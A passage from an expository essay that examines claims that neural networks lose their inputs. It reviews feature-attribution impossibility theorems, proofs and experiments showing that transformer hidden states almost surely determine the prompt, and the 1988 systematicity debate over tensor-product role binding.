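Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope is 0 for the first half, where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 1 for the second half, so each input again gets 1/2.

Both methods depend on further choices. If the baseline for integrated gradients is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), then x₁ never changes along the line and x₂ is credited with the whole output. If the missing inputs for the Shapley values vary evenly between 0 and 1 instead of being 0, each input gets 5/12. The shares then add up to 5/6, because the output already averages 1/6 before either input takes its actual value. The right baseline is even less clear for text. Deleting "not" from a sentence and replacing it with "often" both remove it, but a model may respond quite differently to the two changes.

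*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews the main methods of this kind and identifies five such choices, including the baseline, the path and the way of averaging over missing inputs. It concludes that the results are meaningful only relative to these choices, and that researchers should report them. That seems right. The rows of the table disagree because each is a correct answer to a different question, such as "What would happen without x₁?" or "What is a fair way to divide the output?"

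### Does the ambiguity come from lost information?

This ambiguity remains even with an invertible activation function, so non-invertibility does not cause it. With leaky ReLU in place of ReLU, the output for (1, 1) is still 1, and removing either input still brings it down to 0. With both inputs at 0 the output is −0.01, so the Shapley values are 0.505 each instead of 0.5. Adding two units that pass x₁ and x₂ on unchanged, so that the layer loses no information, would not help either, because the two inputs would still act jointly and there would still be several ways to divide their joint effect.

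Conversely, the weighted sum in the 0.87 example loses information, but its attribution isn't ambiguous. Removing the first input lowers the output by 0.60, and Shapley values, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and the frozen gate all assign that input 0.60. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) generalizes this agreement. For smooth enough models, any method that meets a few standard requirements gives the slope times the input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear.

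The ambiguity therefore comes from inputs that interact, not from different inputs that give the same output.

### Impossibility theorems

Several theorems limit what one can learn about a model from a list of scores, one per input. The best known, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022), covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, meaning one whose functions can bend often enough. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing.

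Two models with a single input show how this can happen. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The first model computes f(x) = x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But if the input increases slightly, the first model's output rises and the second's falls, and nobody can predict which will happen from the score alone.

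The theorem shows that the scores can be useless when nobody knows anything more about the model, not that they always are. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Shapley values have both, although people sometimes summarise the theorem as showing that the two contradict each other. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the question is specific enough, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than many of the more elaborate methods.

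Srinivas and Fleuret had proved a related result for functions made of linear pieces. They showed that a list with one score per input cannot both determine the output when combined with the input and stay the same within each linear piece. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, so D scores are one too few to describe it. In their example, a function equals 3x₁ + x₂ whenever both inputs exceed 1 and follows other formulas elsewhere. Integrated gradients give x₁ the higher score at (4, 4), by 10 to 6, but give x₂ the higher score at (1.5, 1.5), by 3.5 to 2.5, even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret's solution was to score the units inside the network as well, which requires access to the network.

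*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear function. It proves instead that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. Group scores suit the unit with two keys, where a score of 1 for x₁ and x₂ together is less misleading than any way of splitting it between them.

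Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. By this standard, SHAP scores are informative about decision trees of limited depth but not of unlimited depth. Slopes are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at a single point can change without affecting its predictions on any finite sample of other points. They become informative if they are bounded and can't change too quickly. Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations are useful for every input only if the model is already simple.

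Their proofs concern tabular data, such as loan applications, but the conjecture seems to count against scores on language models too. Golden's matrices change drastically when the input moves a short distance from the prompt, so the models don't appear to vary gently enough for slopes to be informative.

However, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues and the definition used by Günther and colleagues both concern someone who has only the scores and limited background knowledge. A person with the model's weights can compute any prediction directly. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, that person would learn nothing new from SHAP scores, because the weights already determine the function. People with all the weights still don't understand most of what a language model does, but they already have complete information about the function, so theorems about missing information don't show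 that understanding it is impossible.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of limit, which concerns retraining. If two inputs are strongly correlated, such as a customer's income and debt-to-income ratio, equally good models can rely mostly on one or mostly on the other. No ranking can then order all the inputs, match each model and stay the same from one training run to the next. In a survey of 77 public datasets, rankings changed with the random seed in 68%. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the correlated inputs tied. The instability matters to a regulator who wants to know why a bank refuses loans, but it doesn't make the scores for any single model wrong. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

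Four runs of the model are enough to test the unit with two keys on every combination of its inputs being on or off. The output is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Those four outputs describe the unit better than any two scores could, and nobody has to decide how to divide the credit between the inputs. But the number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a prompt of 20 tokens would need more than a million runs.

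## Does a language model lose the text it is given?

Saba claims that a network loses the components of its input. In a language model those components are the tokens of the prompt, which makes the claim testable. If no two prompts ever produce the same hidden state, then each state corresponds to only one prompt, and mathematically the text is not lost, however scrambled it looks.

### How wide a layer has to be

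Two units with opposite weights let us recover a pre-activation from ReLU, as they do from GELU. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two ReLU units preserve any number, and 2n units preserve any list of n numbers.

Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n units to be injective on all real vectors. The argument for a layer without biases starts with an input x for which no pre-activation is exactly 0. Each unit is then active for exactly one of x and −x. Recovering x takes at least n active units, because x has n unknown entries, and recovering −x takes at least n others. An injective layer with exactly 2n units always consists of pairs with opposite weights, up to a positive scaling factor.

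A layer with random weights needs more units to be injective. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and the layer has many inputs, it is almost certainly injective with at least 10.5 times as many units as inputs, and almost certainly not injective with at most 3.3 times as many. The feedforward layers of the original transformer have four times as many units as inputs, so neither result covers them.

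Even if the units in a transformer block are injective, the block can still merge different vectors when it reduces its 2,048 activations to 512 numbers and when it adds those numbers to the residual stream. But a layer that merges some vectors may not merge any of the ones it actually receives. Puthawala and colleagues point out that applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. The second ReLU isn't injective over all vectors, but it receives only vectors without negative entries, which it doesn't change. So checking a model layer by layer won't show whether it loses the text unless one also knows which vectors reach each layer.

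### A model small enough to check by hand

Compared with all real vectors, very few can reach any layer of a language model, because every prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Take a toy model with three tokens, a, b and c, whose embeddings are the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Its hidden state at the first position is the embedding of the first token. At the second position it is the embedding of the second token plus 0.3 times that of the first. The nine possible two-token prompts then give these final states:

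| | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token a | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| First token b | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| First token c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

All nine weighted sums are different, so one sum is enough to identify both tokens, even though it combines two inputs, as the sum in Saba's 0.87 example does.

Some weights would give two different prompts the same number. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, the prompts ab and ba both give 3. With 1/3, ab and ca both give 2⅓. But only a few exact values do this, so a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them.

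### Why different prompts almost surely stay apart

Nikolaou and colleagues, who presented their theorem at the ICLR conference in 2026, proved the same thing for full-sized transformers. The theorem covers decoder-only models, the standard kind of language model, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one. Training then takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the following holds for all prompts s and s′ up to the maximum length:

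if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights after training, and r is the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

The proof holds two prompts fixed and treats the weights as the variable. Let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide at exactly those weights for which h is 0, so the task is to show that such weights are vanishingly rare.

First, h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials, GELU and SiLU are real-analytic, and so is any function made by adding, multiplying or composing such functions, or by dividing by one that is never 0. A transformer is built entirely in this way. Softmax consists of exponentials and a division, and layer normalisation adds a small constant to keep its divisor above 0. A real-analytic function is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of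 measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane.

ReLU lacks this property because it is 0 for all negative inputs but not 0 everywhere. If the toy model applied ReLU to its sum, all nine prompts would give 0 whenever the embeddings were negative and the weight was positive, which is true for a sizeable region of the possible weights. The theorem therefore does not cover models with ReLU, although none of the 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues list uses it.

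It remains to show that h is not 0 everywhere, which requires only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off the attention and feedforward layers, so that the final state is just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding, and choose embeddings that make this sum different for the two prompts. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token there. So for every pair of prompts, the weights that make them collide have measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make at least one pair collide also have measure zero. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that the argument depends on this finiteness and doesn't directly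 extend to an infinite set of inputs.

Training could still ruin the result by herding many different initial weights onto the rare bad ones. A gradient descent step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. For a model with one weight and the loss θ²/2, a step of size 1 sends every θ to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that transformers don't collapse like this. The factor by which a step stretches or shrinks small volumes is itself an analytic function of the weights, and they exhibit a setting at which it isn't 0. It is therefore 0 almost nowhere, and a step can't squash a region with volume onto a set without any. After every step the weights still have a continuous distribution, which gives the bad set probability zero. (Nikolaou and colleagues credit Sutter and colleagues, who were writing about causal abstraction, with an earlier proof for untrained models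 and the states at all positions together.)

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular model is free of collisions. Anyone can build a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also store weights with finite precision, so the possible weights form a grid, and the set of weights that cause collisions can include points on that grid even though it has no volume. Von Strauss says the guarantee for training may fail when the optimiser rounds or clips. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between states. The toy model with a weight of 0.3333 would satisfy it, although the states for ab and ca would differ by only 0.0001. Researchers therefore have to test the models people use to find out whether states collide or nearly collide.

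### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code on GitHub. In each model they tested, including the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared the last-token states of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs of prompts. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. But von Strauss found that hidden states themselves get longer from layer to layer. Relative to their length, the gaps stay roughly the same.

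Random prompts are an easy test because most of them have little in common. So Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They did this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's much smaller vocabulary must have given fewer.

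These searches can't prove that a model is injective, because 343 billion is tiny compared with the 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens. But they make it very unlikely that collisions are common among the prompts people write.

### Reading a prompt back one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm, SipIt, that avoids trying every possible prompt by using the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

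Suppose someone has the toy model's states, 1 and 2.3, but not the prompt. Running the model on a, b and c gives 1, 2 and 4 at the first position, so the first token must be a. With a as the first token, trying a, b and c as the second gives 1.3, 2.3 and 4.3. Only b matches, so the prompt is ab.

Each position takes at most as many tries as there are tokens in the vocabulary. For a 20-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, that is at most about 2.6 million tries, whereas testing every possible prompt of that length would take about 10¹⁰². SipIt usually needs far fewer than 2.6 million because it uses gradients to pick promising candidates first.

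Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful text and 10 random tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Their brute-force version, which also goes position by position but tries tokens in random order, was equally accurate but took about 3,890 seconds. An older method, which uses gradients to search for prompts without going position by position, took over 6,000 seconds and recovered nothing.

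SipIt runs the model forwards on a guess and checks whether the resulting activations match the ones it was given. It never has to reverse GELU, layer normalisation or softmax, so their non-invertibility is not an obstacle.

A later experiment shows that accuracy also depends on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted GPT-2 Small by putting a continuous vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusting it until the model's hidden state matched the target. They then looked for a real token near that vector. With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the more thorough search recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered all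 of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

Most failures were near misses on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie so close together that a slightly inaccurate vector is matched to the wrong one. Rare words and numbers were easier to recover. The hidden states themselves were unambiguous, since feeding the recovered tokens back into the model showed whether the recovery had worked. The total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and was about ten billion times larger by the end of a wrong one. Someone who recovers a prompt this way can therefore confirm that it is correct without seeing the original.

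### How much the last state gives up on its own

SipIt and the method of Słowikowski and Majewski both need the hidden states at every position. The theorem covers the harder case where only the last token's state is available. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from that state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

The toy model shows why it is hard to recover the text from the last state alone. One can identify the first token from the state 1, then use 2.3 to identify the second. If only 2.3 is available, one has to consider both tokens together, and the number of combinations multiplies with every further position.

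Researchers have instead trained separate networks to recover the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate a last-token state into vectors that another language model can take as input, then used that model to try to reconstruct the text. They recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages, with the best results for Gemma-7B. Recovery was worse for longer passages, though the output usually still had the right topic.

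Badger concludes that models trained to predict the next token retain "not very much" of their input. On 512-token texts, his decoder identified 5.0% of the tokens for a small transformer trained this way, compared with 4.7% for the same transformer without any training. When he instead trained the encoder to reproduce its whole input, the same procedure identified 33.5%. His explanation is that predicting one token usually takes only a few of the earlier ones, so training doesn't reward a model for storing the others in its last state.

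This is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also applies to untrained transformers, which gave the lowest score of all, so a low score doesn't show that different prompts produce the same state. Each prompt can produce a different state, with the differences arranged in a way that no feasible decoder can use. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when an attempt to read something from a hidden state fails, it isn't because the information is missing. They are right in exact arithmetic, but a difference in the ninth decimal place is of little use to a decoder, and probably of little use to the model's own later layers.

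### Rounding and noise

The two closest states in the toy model's table are 2.3, for ab, and 2.2, for ca. The distance between them, 0.1, is the table's margin. Errors smaller than 0.05 can't make any two of the nine states coincide, but rounding to whole numbers turns the states for ab, ba and ca all into 2.

From this limit of half the margin, von Strauss derives a simple test for rounding. If a hidden state has d entries and the permitted values are spaced δ apart, rounding is safe as long as

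δ < margin / √d

In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so the spacing has to be less than 1/64 of the margin.

People often round a model's numbers to save memory, and the effect of this quantization depends greatly on which numbers they round. Weight quantization rounds the weights, but the model can still compute its hidden states at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts they tried on a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, in about nine minutes each. These results are expected, because a model with rounded weights is a slightly different model.

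Activation quantization rounds the hidden states. Von Strauss extracted states for up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts from Llama 3 and Qwen models and rounded them afterwards. He found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where each entry can take only about 16 values, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, most of them in the deeper layers. His rounding was crude. It used one scale for a whole layer, so a few extreme entries could stretch the scale until many ordinary ones rounded to the same value. The model also never ran on the rounded states, so the experiment shows only that a coarse copy of a hidden state can lose the prompt.

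He also reports that the hidden state moves less per changed token as prompts get longer, which would bring long prompts closer to colliding. Part of this probably comes from his measure, which divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Two unrelated prompts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length even if the distance stays the same. Relative to the size of the states, his margins hardly changed between 16 and 512 tokens.

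Because models have finite precision, some very long prompts must share the same last-token state. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so its last-token state isn't injective over all the prompts it accepts. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind, under which a transformer with finite precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs of a given length. Nearly all of the possible prompts are gibberish, though, and the count doesn't show that any two texts a person might write share a state. The limit also doesn't affect SipIt, which uses a separate state for every token.

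Deliberate noise can hide a prompt, but it also makes the model's predictions worse. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of text fragments exactly from clean GPT-2 states, and none after adding one kind of carefully shaped noise. He then tested 1,536 variants of noise to find one that would protect the prompt without spoiling the model's predictions, and none did even moderately well at both. The attacker in that test only had to pick the right text out of a large set of candidates, which is easier than reconstructing it from scratch. Still, the result suggests that the prompt isn't preserved only in tiny differences that any disturbance would wipe out.

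### From hidden states to outputs

The last step, which turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities, could still map different states to the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show that this almost surely doesn't happen to the states of different prompts. The operations in this step are also analytic, so the proof again needs only one setting of the weights for each pair of prompts that gives them different outputs. They construct this setting by choosing the final matrix so that the first token in the vocabulary scores highest for one prompt and the second token scores highest for the other. The complete list of next-token probabilities therefore identifies the prompt, subject to the same caveats about precision.

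Hu and colleagues used this to look for hidden instructions. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it produce thousands of number sequences, and then searched for the instruction that made those sequences most probable. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they recovered named the right animal, although the sequences contained only numbers. The recovery was approximate, since the wording differed from the original, but it shows that text can reveal much of a prompt even when the two seem unrelated.

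A single output token, by contrast, isn't enough to identify the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts but about 128,000 possible next tokens, so on average about 10⁹⁷ prompts must share each next token.

A longer response narrows down the possible prompts without removing the ambiguity. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many. Because a program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different responses, and different prompts can lead to the same one. They trained a network to write text backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it, and used it to work back from a response to a prompt. They aim to find a prompt that would produce a similar response, and it may not be the prompt that somebody typed.

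### What is left of the claim that information is lost

These results mainly address one of the four claims in Saba's argument, that information is lost, and they refute it for prompts and hidden states. A language model's hidden states almost surely determine the prompt in exact arithmetic. Nobody has found two different prompts with the same hidden states at normal precision, and people can recover short prompts exactly within minutes if they have the states at every position. Saba is still right about single units, but the point doesn't extend to the whole network.

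The claim that decompositions are not unique still holds, because knowing exactly what the tokens were doesn't determine how much of the result to attribute to each one. The claim that explaining means running the inference backwards also still holds, but it now gives Saba less support, because GPT-2 Small would count as explained if recovering the input from the result were enough.

The results also do not show that a model's parts have any meaning. The theorem holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights. Its hidden states identify every prompt, although it has not yet learned anything for anyone to understand.

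## Can a vector hold a structure whose parts can be taken out again?

A hidden state can identify a prompt without containing its parts, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without containing its chapters. Saba also wants to be able to recover the parts of a compound and the way they fit together. He credits Fodor and Pylyshyn with the premise that there is no semantics without this, but the premise isn't in their paper. He also says in his Communications of the ACM post that nobody has ever answered their criticism of neural networks, but replies began to appear the year the paper was published.

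### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about the human mind. Connectionists had proposed that thinking consists of activation spreading through a network of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, that thoughts are built from symbols much as sentences are built from words, and that mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged.

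They compared two machines that infer A from A&B. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The symbol "A" is literally part of "A&B", and the same rule turns (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) into (A or B or C). The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

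Their main evidence was that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a separate node, a mind could easily have one without the other, as a tourist can learn a single sentence from a phrase book. It might even be able to drop a clause from premises with one, three or five clauses but not from those with two, four or six.

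Systematicity also requires that a word mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call the principle of compositionality. "Brown cow" describes something that is brown and is a cow because both words keep their meanings in the phrase. "Kicked the bucket", meaning "died", is an exception because knowing what buckets are doesn't help anyone understand it.

Spreading a concept over many units doesn't give it parts of the right kind. A network might represent a cup by activating features such as "has a handle", but "has a handle" isn't a part of the concept the way "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". Building roles into the features doesn't help either. If a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}, it has to represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" by the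 same set.

### Where the invertibility requirement comes from

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense of compositionality, the meaning of a complex symbol is a function of the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. That function doesn't have to be injective, so the meaning of the whole may not determine the parts. Arithmetic is compositional, for example, even though 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both equal 5. A Classical system doesn't need to invert the function to recover the parts, because the expression itself contains them.

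They objected that nodes have no meaningful parts, so nothing is composed in the first place. They didn't claim that composition in networks is irreversible. They also had no objection to a network that implements a Classical system at a lower level, as molecules make up rocks. One could explain such a network's behaviour in terms of symbols, whatever its individual units were doing.

The closest idea to Saba's "invertible compositionality" is van Gelder's functional compositionality, which he used to defend neural networks. His *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* and a longer 1990 article distinguish two ways of combining parts. In concatenative compositionality, the parts are physically present in the whole, as words are in a written sentence. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for recovering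 the parts.

Gödel numbering, a device from logic, is functional but not concatenative. It encodes the sequence 2, 1, 3 as 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Factorising 1,500 recovers the exponents 2, 1 and 3 in order, although they don't appear as parts of the numeral. If semantics required invertible composition, functional compositionality would be enough, and the question would then be whether networks can have it.

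### Binding words to roles

Adding word vectors isn't enough to store a sentence's structure. If John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving the roles vectors too. The items that occupy the roles are called fillers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a table of numbers called their tensor product. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

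T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one be (0.8, −0.6). (The verb would need a third role, and so a third dimension.) For "John loves the girl", the tables are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| The girl as loved one | (2.4, −1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Sum | (3, −1) | (2, 1) |

To find out who the lover is, multiply the summed matrix by the lover's role:

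3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

This gives (1, 2), the vector for John. Multiplying by the other role gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. "The girl loves John" has a different matrix, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). Multiplying it by the lover's role gives (3, 1), the girl.

No single entry of the matrix stands for John, the girl or either role. The 3 in the corner is 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8, but nobody could recover those numbers from the 3 alone, just as Saba could not recover a unit's inputs from 0.87. Anyone who knows the roles can recover John and the girl from the four entries together.

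The recovery is exact because each role vector has length 1 and the two are at right angles. Multiplying T by r₁ gives f₁(r₁·r₁) + f₂(r₂·r₁), which equals f₁ because r₁·r₁ is 1 and r₂·r₁ is 0. If the roles are not at right angles, the result also includes some of the other filler. With the roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, multiplying by the first role returns John plus 0.6 times the girl, or (2.8, 2.6). Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It requires multiplying by an unbinding vector instead of the role itself. In this example, the unbinding vector for the first role is (1, −0.75), whose product with the first role is 1 and with the second is 0, so it returns exactly John, (1, 2).

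The same multiplication works for any filler, including one that the network has never met. Saba's post claims that because networks can't invert their composition, they would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn a simple pattern such as "a human likes something". A tensor product network is a counterexample, since a fixed set of connections can read out whatever vector occupies a role. (Whether training would find such connections is another matter.)

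The method needs many units, since binding a filler with 1,000 entries to a role with 1,000 entries takes a million of them. Storing several structures in one matrix can also bring back the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", then storing the strings ab and cd together gives the same sum as storing ad and cb. Smolensky avoids this by choosing different roles, such as "comes just before b", so that a and c are each tied to the right neighbour.

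The matrix doesn't determine its own roles, a difficulty that bears directly on Saba's argument. Someone who assumed that the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1) would read the fillers (3, 2) and (−1, 1) out of the same matrix, and these also rebuild it exactly. The designer of a network knows which of the infinitely many decompositions is intended, but in a trained network somebody has to discover it.

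### Smaller vectors and approximate recovery

Other replies avoided the growth in size. The recursive auto-associative memory, which Pollack presented in 1988, trains two networks together. The compressor turns two vectors into one of the same width, and the reconstructor turns that vector back into two. To store the tree ((A B) C), the compressor combines A and B, then combines the result with C. The reconstructor splits the final vector into C and a vector for (A B), then splits that vector into A and B.

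The compressor outputs half as many numbers as it takes in, but it only has to distinguish between the trees that actually occur. Recovery is approximate, and errors can build up as the trees get deeper.

David Chalmers used this memory in 1990 to show that a network can work on a compressed structure without unpacking it. He encoded active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive counterparts, then trained a second network to turn each active sentence's vector directly into the passive sentence's vector. This also worked on sentences left out of the second network's training. The conversion depends on who does what to whom, so the second network must have been sensitive to structure, although no vector had words as literal parts. Chrisman, in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, accepts the demonstration but criticizes the memory for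 learning its vectors without regard to the inferences they will later have to support.

Tony Plate kept Smolensky's idea of roles but shrank the table. His method, from the early 1990s, adds up the products of a filler f and a role r along wrapped-around diagonals:

cⱼ = Σₖ fₖ rⱼ₋ₖ

Subscripts below the first entry wrap around to the end. Binding a filler and a role with 1,000 entries each then produces 1,000 numbers instead of a million. Several such bindings can be added together. A similar operation with the role gives back the filler plus noise, partly from the role and partly from the other bindings. A final step compares the noisy result with a list of known fillers and picks the nearest. For long random vectors, the right filler is usually the nearest by a wide margin unless the sum contains too many bindings.

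### Are the recovered parts causes?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that getting the parts out again isn't enough. When a Classical machine holds "A&B", it also holds "A", which can itself cause things to happen. In the matrix above, the network's units have the values 3, −1, 2 and 1. John's vector, (1, 2), can be calculated from those values, but no unit has the value 1 or 2 because it stores part of that vector. On their view, the vector therefore isn't there to cause anything.

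Hadley, who disputes their argument, describes another part of it, which rests on a principle of "nomological necessity". According to the argument, people are systematic as a matter of psychological law, so a good theory must explain why they have to be, not just show that a network can be. A designer could just as well build a network that represents "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Hadley remarks that if this analysis is correct, other existing connectionist systems would probably fail too.

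The two sides never reached agreement. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini used Smolensky's model to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system. Lormand held in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major Classicist who had conceded the point in print. Fodor was still arguing in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution "doesn't work". Connectionists did offer answers, so Saba could fairly say only that the Classicists never accepted one.

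The point about necessity matters for theories of the human mind, but much less for explaining a particular network. If a network represents who loves whom with roles, people can use that fact to explain its outputs, even if a different network might not use roles.

The point about causes is more serious, because being able to extract something doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the matrix by (1, 0). It gets (3, 2), which is a mixture of John and the girl. A researcher who knew the roles could still extract John perfectly, but an explanation that mentioned him as the lover would misdescribe what the network did next.

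But suppose the next layer multiplies by (0.6, 0.8), so its output is exactly John's vector. This output depends on who the lover is but not on who the loved one is. It seems reasonable to say that the lover's vector affects what happens next, even though it is spread over all four entries. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow Classical symbols to be physically spread out, and mention optical storage as an example. They insist that processes respond to the symbols' structure, and the network's next step does so here.

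Researchers can test whether a trained network uses a proposed set of parts by changing one of them. If they think a certain vector holds John in the role of lover, they can replace him with somebody else, say (2, 2), by adding the difference (1, 0) times the role (0.6, 0.8) to the matrix. Its rows become (3.6, −0.2) and (2, 1). If the proposal is right, the network should behave as if it had read a sentence with a different lover and the same loved one. If it answers as before, or produces nonsense, it doesn't use the proposed parts. This test also rules out most of the infinitely many possible decompositions, because they predict the wrong behaviour.

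### Roles and fillers in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues, in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), looked for this kind of structure in recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a single vector as it goes. They trained the networks to encode a sequence of digits as one vector and then reproduce the sequence. Nothing in the training specified roles. The researchers then fitted a second model to approximate those vectors as sums of tensor products, learning one vector for each digit and one for each role. They tried several kinds of roles, such as position from the left, position from the right and place in a tree.

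The key test was whether the original network's decoder could still write out the right digits when given the imitation. If it could, the imitation had kept what the decoder relied on. With suitable roles, the approximations were very good, both for networks that processed the digits in order and for networks that processed them as a tree. Although the encoder applies nonlinear functions at every step, its output was close to a sum of separate parts that could be read out.

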